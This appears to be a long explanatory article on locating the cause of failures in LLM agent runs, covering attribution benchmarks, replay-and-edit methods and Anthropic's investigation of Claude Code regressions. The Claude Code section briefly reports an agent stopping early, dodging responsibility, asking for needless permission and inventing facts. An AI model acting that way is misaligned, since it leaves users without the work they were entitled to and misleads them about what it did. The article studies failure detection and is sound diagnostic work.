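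The check also defines a decisive step more strictly than Who&When does. It counts a step as decisive only if the database can no longer be put right afterwards, whereas Who&When counts any step whose correction would have led to success. By the Who&When definition, an omission can have a decisive step. In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange items using an invented order number, received an error and soon gave up. The failed call changed nothing, so the exchange was still possible, but most readers would call the invented number the mistake that mattered, since a real one might well have saved the run.

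The result therefore shows that many failures have no step that a database check can identify as the cause, so any label for those failures depends on a convention. This is a weaker claim than saying that 89% of failures have no cause. Any errors in the reference actions also affect the check, and many of the original airline tasks have known faults.

### Always naming the last step

Naagarajan and Streif needed a convention for labeling omissions, so they chose the point where the agent gave up, meaning the transfer to a human or the last use of a tool. That point is nearly always at the end of the run. Always choosing the last step, without reading anything, was right for 96% of Llama 3.1 8B's retail failures and 88% of its airline failures. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, it was right for 67% of the airline failures.

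No method that the researchers tested on these runs did as well. GPT-4o tended to choose an early mistake, which may have been a sensible answer to a different question. When the researchers told another model, Mistral Small, to label an omission at the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on the 8B airline runs and from 5% to 31% on the 70B runs. Much of the apparent inability to read the log therefore came from a difference in definitions.

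On 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best of three fixed rules (always choosing the first, middle or last step) scored 44%. Random guessing scored 43%, so knowing the usual position no longer helped.

Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the score of the best fixed rule from every method's accuracy:

gain = accuracy of the method − accuracy of the best fixed rule

On the 126 short logs of Who&When, always naming the first step is right 20 times, or 15.9%. RAFFLES, a published system that uses language models as judges, is right 65 times, or 51.6%, a gain of 35.7 percentage points over that rule. On the 58 long logs, the best fixed rule, always naming the last step, is right 12.1% of the time. The table shows ten published results after this correction.

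| Method | Logs | Accuracy | Gain (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | +36 | +25 to +46 |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the right answers | Short | 42.9% | +27 | +16 to +37 |
| CORRECT | Short | 38.1% | +22 | +12 to +33 |
| AgenTracer-8B, not given them | Short | 37.3% | +21 | +11 to +32 |
| Best original Who&When method | Short | 25.4% | +10 | −1 to +19 |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | +17 | +2 to +31 |
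| RAFFLES | Long | 27.6% | +16 | +2 to +29 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Long | 20.7% | +9 | −5 to +21 |
| CORRECT | Long | 17.2% | +5 | −7 to +17 |
| Best original Who&When method | Long | 8.6% | −3 | −14 to +7 |

Six of the ten keep a clear advantage. The best original method has no clear advantage on either set, and on long logs it did worse than always naming the last step. A slightly better rule for short logs, always naming the *second* step, is right 26% of the time, which is above the original method's 25.4% but still well below RAFFLES.

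None of the methods that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves on agents' logs had a gain that survived their statistical correction. The newest general models probably do better than these rules. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52% on a subset of the short logs, which would be a gain of about 36 points if the labels in that subset fall in similar places.

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found a shortcut other than position in ALFAgent, a benchmark of runs with planted errors. Planting the error leaves no written reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Judges trained on this benchmark beat GPT-4.1 by 41 points. Their scores fell by up to 99 points when the researchers added relevant reasoning after the faulty step, so a company would find such a judge nearly useless on its own logs.

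### Detecting failure without locating it

An omission raises no error, and the agent may still finish with a polite message, so a company may not know that the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether such failures are easier to detect from an agent's internal activations than from its text.

The detector learns only from successful runs. It records the model's activations just before each action and calculates the average and usual spread of each value. It then scores every step of a new run by its distance from those averages, and the run gets the score of its most unusual step. In the table, 0.5 means chance performance and 1 means every failed run scores higher than every successful one.

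| Signal | Score on 660 τ-bench runs |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Text compared with successful runs | 0.55 |
| Mistral Small as a judge | 0.43 |

The judge did so badly partly because a successful run can end in the same polite transfer as a failed one. Some tasks require no change to the database, so the text alone may not show whether a run succeeded. The judge was one open model with one prompt, and a judge that could inspect the database might do much better.

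The weak result for text comparison depends on which model plays the customer. In a matched comparison, text comparison scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when an open model did. The activations scored 0.78 and 0.81 in the same two settings, so they seem to be the more dependable signal. But their advantage shrinks on the hardest cases. When the researchers removed every run in which a tool reported an error, the activations scored 0.62 and text comparison 0.58.

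False alarms limit the detector's usefulness. A version that combines activations, text and tool errors catches 63% of failures if the company accepts false alarms on 10% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, it catches about 32 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so a quarter of its alerts are correct. If only 10 fail, 6% of its alerts are correct. Naagarajan and Streif suggest using the scores to decide which runs people review first.

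The detector is also poor at finding the responsible step. The step it rated most unusual matched the label in 53% of the 8B airline failures and 12% of the retail failures, far less often than the last step did.

### The case for one label

Despite these problems, a developer has to decide what to fix first, and a list of every questionable step may not help much. *DCFA* (2026) defends the decisive error as the most actionable point for a repair. A label can be useful for this purpose even if other labels are also correct, as long as people apply the same rule each time.

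Several recent benchmarks and methods set rules for choosing which error to count as the cause. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) picks the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired, and excludes later steps that only carry it out, pass it on or reveal it. If one agent gives another an instruction that already contains the error, and the second agent simply follows it, the fault lies with the instruction. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prefers the first step where the agent had enough information to act correctly but made the error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses fixed rules of responsibility to choose when several repairs could each have made the run succeed.

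Rules like these would settle some of the disputes that Ma and colleagues found. In one run, the orchestrator told a file-reading agent to open a PDF that the browsing agent had apparently never downloaded. Under the *LongRCA Bench* rule, the error was the orchestrator's instruction. The calendar case is harder to settle, because the orchestrator's instruction was wrong and the browsing agent did something else.

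A developer could also look for the missed check, the point where an agent should have noticed the error. *TraceElephant*'s rule, which Chen and colleagues used, picks this point when a later agent's job is to catch mistakes. Before any discussion, their annotators agreed slightly more on which agent was at fault (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72) than on which step (0.64). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it, which implies a missed opportunity in about 63% of all failed runs.

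Each rule leads to a different repair. In the passenger's log, the planner made the earliest error, so repairing it prevents this mistake. A better checker might catch mistakes by other agents too. If half of the airline's engineers follow one rule and half follow the other, the airline will learn little from their totals about which component fails most often.

A single label is least helpful when the failure is an omission. If the transfer to a human is labelled the decisive step, the developer learns that the agent gave up, but not whether it misread the policy, lacked a tool or stopped too soon. The airline could record the rule behind each label, along with any other step that might have prevented the failure if corrected. An engineer could then check those other steps if the first repair failed.

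## Editing one step and running the agent again

An engineer who labels the search in the refund run as the decisive step is predicting how a run that never happened would have gone. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) conclude in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that an engineer cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it by reading a finished log. The engineer can test the prediction by restoring the run to the moment before the search, correcting the search and letting the agent continue.

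### DoVer's four stages

Ma and colleagues describe a cause of failure inferred from a log as an "untested hypothesis". Their system, DoVer ("do-then-verify"), tests these hypotheses automatically in four stages.

1. A language model divides the log into attempts. Each attempt begins with a plan and includes the steps that follow from it, and a new one begins when the agents replan.
2. For each attempt, the model names the agent and step that went wrong and gives a reason.
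3. The model turns this diagnosis into an edit, which either rewrites an instruction from the orchestrator to another agent or changes the orchestrator's plan.
4. Software restores the agents' saved state at that step, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times for each edit.

In the run about the Chicago landmark, DoVer edited a step so that the browsing agent would search NASA's picture archive using the dates in the question and phrases such as "city lights", instead of scrolling through it. The agents then found the entry, traced it to the Marquette Building and named the architects.

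DoVer counts a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three edited runs succeed. It counts one as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but still made little or no progress, and as partially validated if the agents instead came at least one milestone closer to the answer. The remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents did not follow the edited instruction.

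| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Edited runs that succeeded | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA tasks used in Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| Other GAIA tasks, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |
| GSMPlus (arithmetic problems) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

The first three rows come from Magentic-One and the last from a group of agents that solve mathematics problems. In their summary of the Magentic-One results, Ma and colleagues say that editing a step and rerunning the agent turned 18–28% of failed attempts into successes and validated or refuted 30–60% of hypotheses.

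A refuted diagnosis may still be correct, because an edited run can also fail when the edit was a poor correction or a second error remained. In other cases the diagnosis is clearly wrong. DoVer attributed one failure to the browsing agent not finding a data file, but the agent had already opened that file. The agent opened it again as the edit instructed, and the run still failed.

Some of DoVer's inconclusive results revealed that the browsing agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or process PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer's edits solved three tasks whose results had been inconclusive.

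For comparison, Ma and colleagues tried two methods in which a model criticizes the final answer and tries to improve it. Neither fixed any of the 26 failed runs on the GAIA tasks from Who&When, which suggests that correcting an early step works better than criticizing the final answer. But the researchers did not report what happens when the agents resume from the same points without an edit, so it is unclear how many of the successes would have happened anyway.

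### Repair or luck

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes SymTrace, a system that records every request the agents send to a model or tool, along with the reply and the order of events. To replay a run, SymTrace restarts the agents from the beginning. It checks each request against the record and returns the stored reply instead of calling the model or tool again. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. At the chosen step, SymTrace adds the edit to the request sent to the model and lets the rest of the run proceed live.

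In a replay of the refund run, for example, the search would return last year's page from the record even if the airline had since taken it down.

The SymFail dataset contains 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems, all using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each system attempted 200 web tasks, for a total of 600 runs. Three people independently marked the earliest step in each failed run where someone could have corrected the error, and a fourth made the final decision.

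Luan and colleagues first tested whether a failure recurs without any edits. Rerunning the whole task reproduced the same failure 68% of the time, while replaying the record up to the marked step and running the agent live from there reproduced it 81% of the time. The same failure occurred in all three attempts for 41% of cases with full reruns and 52% with replay.

The replayed part matched the record every time, so the remaining variation came from the live part or from errors by the LLM judge that compared the failures. In 71% of cases, the record covered only two or three events before the marked step, so replay held little fixed. Replay's advantage over a full rerun was about 10 percentage points in those cases and 26 points when the record covered at least nine events.

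The researchers then tried to repair the failures.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired (of 536) |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the whole task without guidance | 3 | 37 (6.9%) |
| Retry after reflecting on the failed answer | 3 | 23 (4.3%) |
| Retry with general criticism | 3 | 20 (3.7%) |
| General edit at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.7%) |
| General edit at the last step | 1 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Targeted edit at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.1%) |

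To choose the suspicious step, a program looks for four symptoms: the agent breaks a requirement of the task, repeats an action without progress, continues after an unresolved error, or departs from the plan. A model then confirms or rejects each finding. The targeted edit contains a description of the symptom, the evidence for it, and a request that the agent reconsider.

The edits at random and last steps show that resuming from some point in the run is not enough. But those edits contained only a general request to recheck the task and correct any problem, so the targeted edit differed from them in both location and content. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two. Placing the general request at the suspicious step would have separated them.

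A correct answer on a retry does not prove that the original failure was fixed. In one task, agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but they never obtained the weather records. On a retry without guidance, they gave the correct answer, 30%, but reported relying on general historical patterns.

Chance can also turn successes into failures. When the researchers reran 54 successful runs three times each, 39 failed at least once. Coding agents vary too, though apparently less. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) compares pairs of runs of the same task under the same settings and reports that the two runs received different grades in 13% of pairs for Claude Code and 14% for Codex.

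The low success rate of whole-task retries in SymFail may not apply to agents in better working order. The retry prompts asked for a final answer and a note on what evidence would be needed, which may have discouraged the agents from gathering that evidence. In two of the four failures that SymFail describes in detail, the agents had only a placeholder instead of a shopping site's address, so retrying could not help them reach the site.

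### Comparing edited and unedited replays

To find out what an edit contributes, an engineer needs to run the agent many times from the same restored point, with and without the edit:

effect of the edit = success rate with the edit − success rate without it

Suppose the airline restores the refund run just after the search. In 20 replays it leaves last year's policy in place. The assistant notices the old date in some of them, searches again and issues a credit, so 6 of the 20 succeed. In another 20 replays the airline substitutes this year's policy, and 15 succeed. The effect is 75% − 30% = 45 percentage points. With n replays in each group and success rates p and q, the usual margin of error is

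1.96 × √( p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n )

which gives 28 points here. The true effect is therefore probably between 17 and 73 points. The airline can be fairly confident that the edit helps, but not how much.

If only 11 of the edited replays had succeeded, the effect would have been 25 points with a margin of 30, and the edit might have done nothing. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 176 replays in each group. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that two sets of eight continuations from the same history had exactly the same success rate in only 15 of 30 cases. Its method therefore runs 32 continuations before identifying a decisive step.

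*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds a benchmark around this comparison. The agents are small models that pay refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records in a simulated retailer's back office. Another model reads a failed run and chooses one step to change and an action to replace it with. The software restores the exact state before that step, then lets the original agent continue five times from the replacement action and five times from the original one.

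On 62 failed runs, edits chosen by the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 points. Edits chosen by the 12 other models raised it by 32 to 48 points. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

Canale and Soulis kept only failures that recurred in at least four of five replays from the point before the agent's first irreversible action. Unedited replays from that point succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. But when the researchers restarted the same runs from randomly chosen steps, again without an edit, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. An engineer therefore can't assume that the unedited success rate at one step applies at another.

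This matters for DoVer, which treats a hypothesis as validated if two of three reruns succeed. If every run had a 27.7% chance of succeeding without a useful edit, about 19% of useless edits would pass. If the chance were 3%, roughly the success rate of whole-task retries on Magentic-One in SymFail, almost none would. The lower figure is more plausible because DoVer's tasks were hard and its agents weak, but settling the question would require replaying the runs from the same points without edits.

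### Edits that supply the answer

Even a large, well-measured effect doesn't prove that the edited step caused the wrong answer. An edit that supplies the correct answer can make a run succeed no matter what originally went wrong, so a correction should fix only the error.

DoVer is open to this objection because the model that writes its edits is given the correct answer to the task. In the Chicago case, the edit may have corrected a bad search strategy, or it may have supplied a better one than the browsing agent could devise. SymTrace's targeted edits are less open to the objection because Luan and colleagues excluded the reference answer and the grader's verdict from the information used to write them.

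Canale and Soulis restrict edits further. They tell the diagnosing model that the run failed but not which check it failed. The model can change only one action, and the software deletes any explanation attached to that action, so the edit can't contain a plan for the rest of the run. But the edited action can still contain part of the answer, such as the correct refund amount.

Edits that only make the agent read a document or record avoid most of this difficulty, because the agent still has to work out the right action from information that was already available. In ReplayRCA, such edits raised success by 41 points, while edits that redid the faulty operation directly raised it by 47 points, though on a different mix of failures. An airline, for example, could make its assistant open the current policy without telling it what the policy implies.

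### Several edits that work

One failed run in ReplayRCA shows how different repairs can compete. An agent was handling a claim for late deliveries and failed because its email to the customer was missing something or incorrect. Three models proposed edits at three different steps:

| Diagnosing model | Step | Replacement action | Successes with the edit | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
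| Claude Fable 5.1 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Pay a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The edits at steps 34 and 43 both seem to help, although five replays are too few to measure either effect well. The edit at step 42 apparently hurt. An engineer who tried only Grok's edit might conclude that the failure began with the email, while one who tried only Fable's might conclude that the agent had overlooked an order. Canale and Soulis accept both repairs as valid but distinguish an effective repair from the original cause. To show that step 43 is the earliest decisive step, someone would also have to show that no reasonable correction at any of the 42 earlier steps works.

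Testing one step at a time can also miss a cause. For example, the refund in euros comes out right only when both the fare and the exchange rate are corrected.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, handles such cases with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. It adds the corrections in every possible order and averages how much each one improves the result. If the fare is corrected first, that correction adds 0 and correcting the exchange rate then adds 1. The opposite order swaps these values, so each step gets a share of one half. In a test on an artificial system, Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for two interacting steps and about 0 for a third step. The method is still unproven on real agents, where testing every combination of ten possible corrections would take 1,024 sets of replays.

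### Websites, databases and random numbers

Restoring an agent's conversation doesn't restore the websites and databases it uses. In one SymFail case, Wikipedia accepted a request in the original run but refused it on replay because of too many requests. Such a refusal could make a sound edit look useless.

Recorded replies can also contradict the database. If the airline replayed the refund run past step 5, SymTrace would return the stored message that the refund had succeeded, but it would not recreate the payment in the database. If the assistant then looked up the booking, it would find no refund. Luan and colleagues warn that such a replay is reliable only if someone also resets or restores the database, and they did not exclude cases where this might matter.

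Replaying from before step 5 has the opposite risk, because the live part of the run can make a real payment. The airline would need a test copy of its database, or its 40 replays could pay the passenger up to 40 times.

Even a careful copy of an environment's state can leave something out. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each one and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The restored copies matched the saved states by checksum, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

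The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which calls failed. Once the researchers restored that position too, all 24 copies matched the original. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed the fault, because they all matched each other. The final grade never changed in this experiment, so it is unclear how often such differences would alter a conclusion about a real agent.

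Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to report how closely an unedited replay matches the original run, and they found that work on DoVer and similar methods does not report this. If an engineer restores the edited and unedited replays in the same way, comparing them can still show what the edit does from that restored state. How closely the unedited replays match the original run determines whether the result also explains the failure the customer experienced.

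### What developers do with rewind and edit

DoVer automates a procedure that developers can also do by hand. Its implementation for Magentic-One adapts AGDebugger, a tool described in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025). AGDebugger saves each agent's state before every message, so a developer can return to any message, edit it and let the agents continue. A diagram shows where the new run branches off. For the browsing agent, the tool saves the page's address and the position on the page, but not everything running inside the page.

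Epperson and colleagues tested the tool with 14 people at Microsoft, using two failed Magentic-One runs of 71 and 90 messages. Six people had 15 minutes per run to look for errors, and they spent about 10 minutes reading before they first edited a message. The other eight received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer.

Those eight people made 24 edits. In 14, they made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table of baseball statistics before reading from it. They simplified an instruction in five edits and changed the plan in the other five.

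Only two of the eight got the agents to the right answer. One had the agents sort the table first, and the other had them write code instead of searching the web. Both edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less influence because the model also reads the long history before them, but two successes are too few to establish this.

Participants rated the ability to go back and edit 4.9 out of 5 on average. None of them changed an agent's standing instructions or its model, although the tool allowed it, and their comments suggested they feared breaking something. Editing a message fixes only that run. If the airline corrects the policy page in one replay but leaves the old page in its collection, the next passenger may still get the wrong refund.

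Participants were also often unsure whether an edit had worked. Agents sometimes ignored the new instruction, and a better result could have been luck. Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times to check whether the improvement is consistent. A developer would also need to rerun the unedited branch the same number of times, since an agent that succeeds in four of five edited runs might have succeeded as often without the edit.

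## How Anthropic traced a decline in Claude Code

An engineer can replay a failure only after finding a run that failed. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic instead had general complaints from many users that Claude Code, its coding agent, had become worse. The company began investigating in early March, but at first its engineers found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and neither the staff's own use of the product nor the company's tests reproduced the problem.

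Anthropic explained the decline on April 23 in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Engineers had made three changes to the harness, and each had made the agent worse for some users. The API, which other software uses to call the model, worked normally throughout.

| Change | In force | Purpose | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Shorter waits | A less intelligent agent |
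| Old reasoning deleted after an idle hour | March 26 – April 10 | Faster, cheaper return to old sessions | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices |
| Length limit in the standing instructions | April 16 – April 20 | Fewer words | Worse code |

The effort change and the deletion of reasoning overlapped for twelve days. During that time, some users had both problems, others had one, and a user who chose high effort and never left a session idle had neither. Anthropic writes that the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three changes was in force for users with the latest version, so complaints about that week need another explanation.

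### A lower default for effort

Claude Code sends an effort setting with every request. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks and how far it gets through a task before it returns to the user. Lowering the setting can therefore make the same model look careless.

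Anthropic lowered the default effort because its model Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the screen appeared frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the decline worth accepting. It announced the change in a dialog box and later added reminders that users could raise the setting, but most users kept the default. On April 7, after more complaints, Anthropic made high effort the default again.

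### Reasoning deleted on every turn

The deletion of reasoning was a real bug, and much harder to find. The history Claude Code sends with every call normally includes the model's earlier reasoning. Anthropic caches recently used histories, which makes the next call cheaper, and discards them after a period of inactivity. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Boris Cherny, who leads the Claude Code team. A user who returns after an hour to a session with 900,000 tokens of history can use a significant share of their limit on one message.

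To reduce this cost, engineers decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of the bug, every later request in that session carried an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to change how the airline calculates refunds. Claude reasons that it must leave an old price table alone because another program reads it, so it edits a different file. When the programmer returns from lunch, the history still shows which file Claude edited but no longer shows why it avoided the table, so Claude may delete the table as unused.

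The repeated deletions also caused repeated cache misses. Anthropic believes these misses made some users reach their usage limits faster than expected, even though the change was supposed to reduce usage.

The bug got past human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of Claude Code. It occurs only in sessions that have been idle, so a test that starts a new session doesn't trigger it. Idle sessions are ordinary for some heavy users, though Anthropic calls them a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison had 11 such sessions open when he read Anthropic's report. In a blog post with the same title, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) estimates that he writes more prompts in old sessions than in new ones.

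Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, involved message queuing on its servers. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers used. Their failure to reproduce the bug in their own sessions did not show that it was absent from the sessions of the people complaining.

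Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards, it gave the faulty code change to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to all the relevant code, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised, and a reviewer that objected to every change would also have found the bug.

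### Removing the prompt line by line

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so before releasing it, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of tests showed no decline, so the company released the line with Opus 4.7 on April 16.

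Engineers found the mistake while investigating the earlier complaints. They removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the length limit lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on April 20.

As with swapping a retriever, if the score reliably differs with and without the line, the line must be the cause, but that finding applies only to the line as part of that prompt. Anthropic attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes".

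A 3% drop is also hard to measure. If an agent completes about 70% of its tasks, it takes roughly 1,800 runs of each version to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 3 points, though running both versions on the same tasks can lower that number. Testing many lines also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 lines and 10 evaluations there are 200 comparisons, and at the usual 95% level about five of them would show a drop by chance alone. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs or comparisons it made. The drop appeared in both models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and withdrawing a line that only saves words does little harm even if the drop was noise.

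InfoQ reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that the limits stayed in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them, but the evidence quoted does not establish this. The user's examples include an instruction to be "short and concise", which is not the line Anthropic withdrew.

### An outside audit of 6,852 session files

Three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, a customer named Stella Laurenzo tried to diagnose the decline from her team's records. Laurenzo is a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. In a GitHub complaint quoted in PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, she wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering" and that the trouble had started in February.

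Claude Code saves each session as a file on the user's machine. Laurenzo's report covers 6,852 of these files from January 30 to April 1, containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. Ben Vanik, who works with her on open-source compilers, posted the same analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He describes the data as his own. Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed it and wrote the text.

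| Period | Files read per edit | Edits to files Claude had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 – February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 |
| February 13 – March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 |
| March 8 – March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 |

The logs show that Claude's behavior in these sessions changed a great deal, and roughly when. The counts of reads and edits come from recorded actions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory or mood. But *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), a blog post about the audit, reports that a public tracker that runs Claude Code on a standard benchmark every day showed nothing unusual at about the same time.

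But the logs can't show how much of the change came from Claude Code, because the work changed too. The percentages in the audit imply about 1,200 edits in the two weeks of the first period and about 14,900 in the 16 days of the last one. Vanik had gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running ten or more, across ten projects. An agent may read less in one project than in another, and a person supervising ten sessions may interrupt more often. Separating these effects would require running the same tasks with the old and new versions.

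Some of the audit's other evidence is weaker than it looks. Vanik wrote a script that detects when Claude tries to stop early, dodge responsibility or ask for needless permission. It went off 173 times in 17 days after March 8 and never before. However, he added each phrase to the script after a particular incident, so the script couldn't haveflagged earlier uses of that phrase when they happened. The lack of earlier detections means little unless he also ran the finished script on the older sessions. The audit's breakdown by type of behavior also adds up to 149, not 173.

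The audit counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, and attributes much of this 80-fold rise to failed attempts and corrections. The February count is probably incomplete, because the audit's percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls between January 30 and February 12 alone. That is roughly ten tool calls for each request counted in all of February, compared with only one or two per request in March.

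Another claim is that Anthropic rations reasoning when its servers are busy. After March 8, the audit's measure of the amount of reasoning varied 8.8-fold between hours of the day, up from 2.6-fold. But the highest value comes from only 13 blocks of reasoning recorded at 1 a.m. Without that hour and another with only 50 blocks, the variation is again 2.6-fold.

### Hidden reasoning or less reasoning

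The audit's main explanation concerns the files Claude Code saved. Between March 5 and March 12, the text of Claude's reasoning disappeared from them. According to the audit, this matched the decline in quality "precisely".

Each block of reasoning still had a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna explains in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that the signature contains the reasoning in encrypted form. In 7,146 blocks that had both a signature and text, the two lengths were closely correlated (0.97), so the audit used signatures to estimate how much Claude was still reasoning. The typical block fell from about 2,200 characters before February 9 to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. After the text disappeared, it was about 600.

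These estimates count against the audit's own explanation, because reasoning shrank in February, while users could still read it, and did not shrink further once it was hidden. They fit the reply from Cherny (bcherny on the forum Hacker News), who wrote that the setting hides reasoning from the display without affecting how much the model does.

Cherny said reasoning might also have decreased because of the lower effort default or "adaptive thinking", which was introduced with Opus 4.6 on February 9 and lets the model decide how long to think. A user replied that they had learned of the new effort default only after quality had "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day of work.

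The lower default can't explain most of what the audit found. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default. Laurenzo also reported that no combination of effort settings fixed the problem, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. The introduction of adaptive thinking fits the dates better, but so does the arrival of a new model. The audit compares periods rather than models, so it can't separate the two.

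There is some direct evidence against adaptive thinking. Cherny later read five sessions that another user had submitted, all of which ran at high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages, and it was right on the turns where it reasoned at length. Cherny suggested turning adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. One user replied that this made a huge difference, but the user who had submitted the sessions soon reported similar errors with it off. Five sessions are too few to show whether adaptive thinking was the cause. Replaying the failed turns several times, with adaptive thinking on and off, would be a much better test.

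Anthropic's report of April 23 doesn't mention adaptive thinking, and the earliest change it describes dates from March 4, so it doesn't explain the February decline in these logs. The report and the audit describe similar symptoms, but the audit ends on April 1, so it covers only about a week of the reasoning bug and none of the length limit.

### Faults below the agent in 2025

Anthropic had investigated a similar wave of complaints in August and September 2025. Its report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced that decline to the servers that run the models.

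- **Misrouted requests.** From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change to how Anthropic spread the load raised the share to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
- **Corrupted output.** On August 25, a faulty setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips made very unlikely tokens likely. A few users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of a reply, or code with obvious errors.
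- **A compiler bug.** In late August, a change to the code that chooses each token exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips.

About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted independently, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted. In practice, a user whose request reached the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had a bad experience for a long time while others saw nothing wrong.

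The compiler bug shows how a workaround can hide a second fault. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software then picks one from the most likely. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes vanished, and added a workaround. They later traced the error to parts of the calculation that ran at different levels of precision and ranked different tokens first. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong ones.

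This fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers confirmed it for Haiku 3.5. They never reproduced it for Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution, so nobody knows whether the fault had affected that model.

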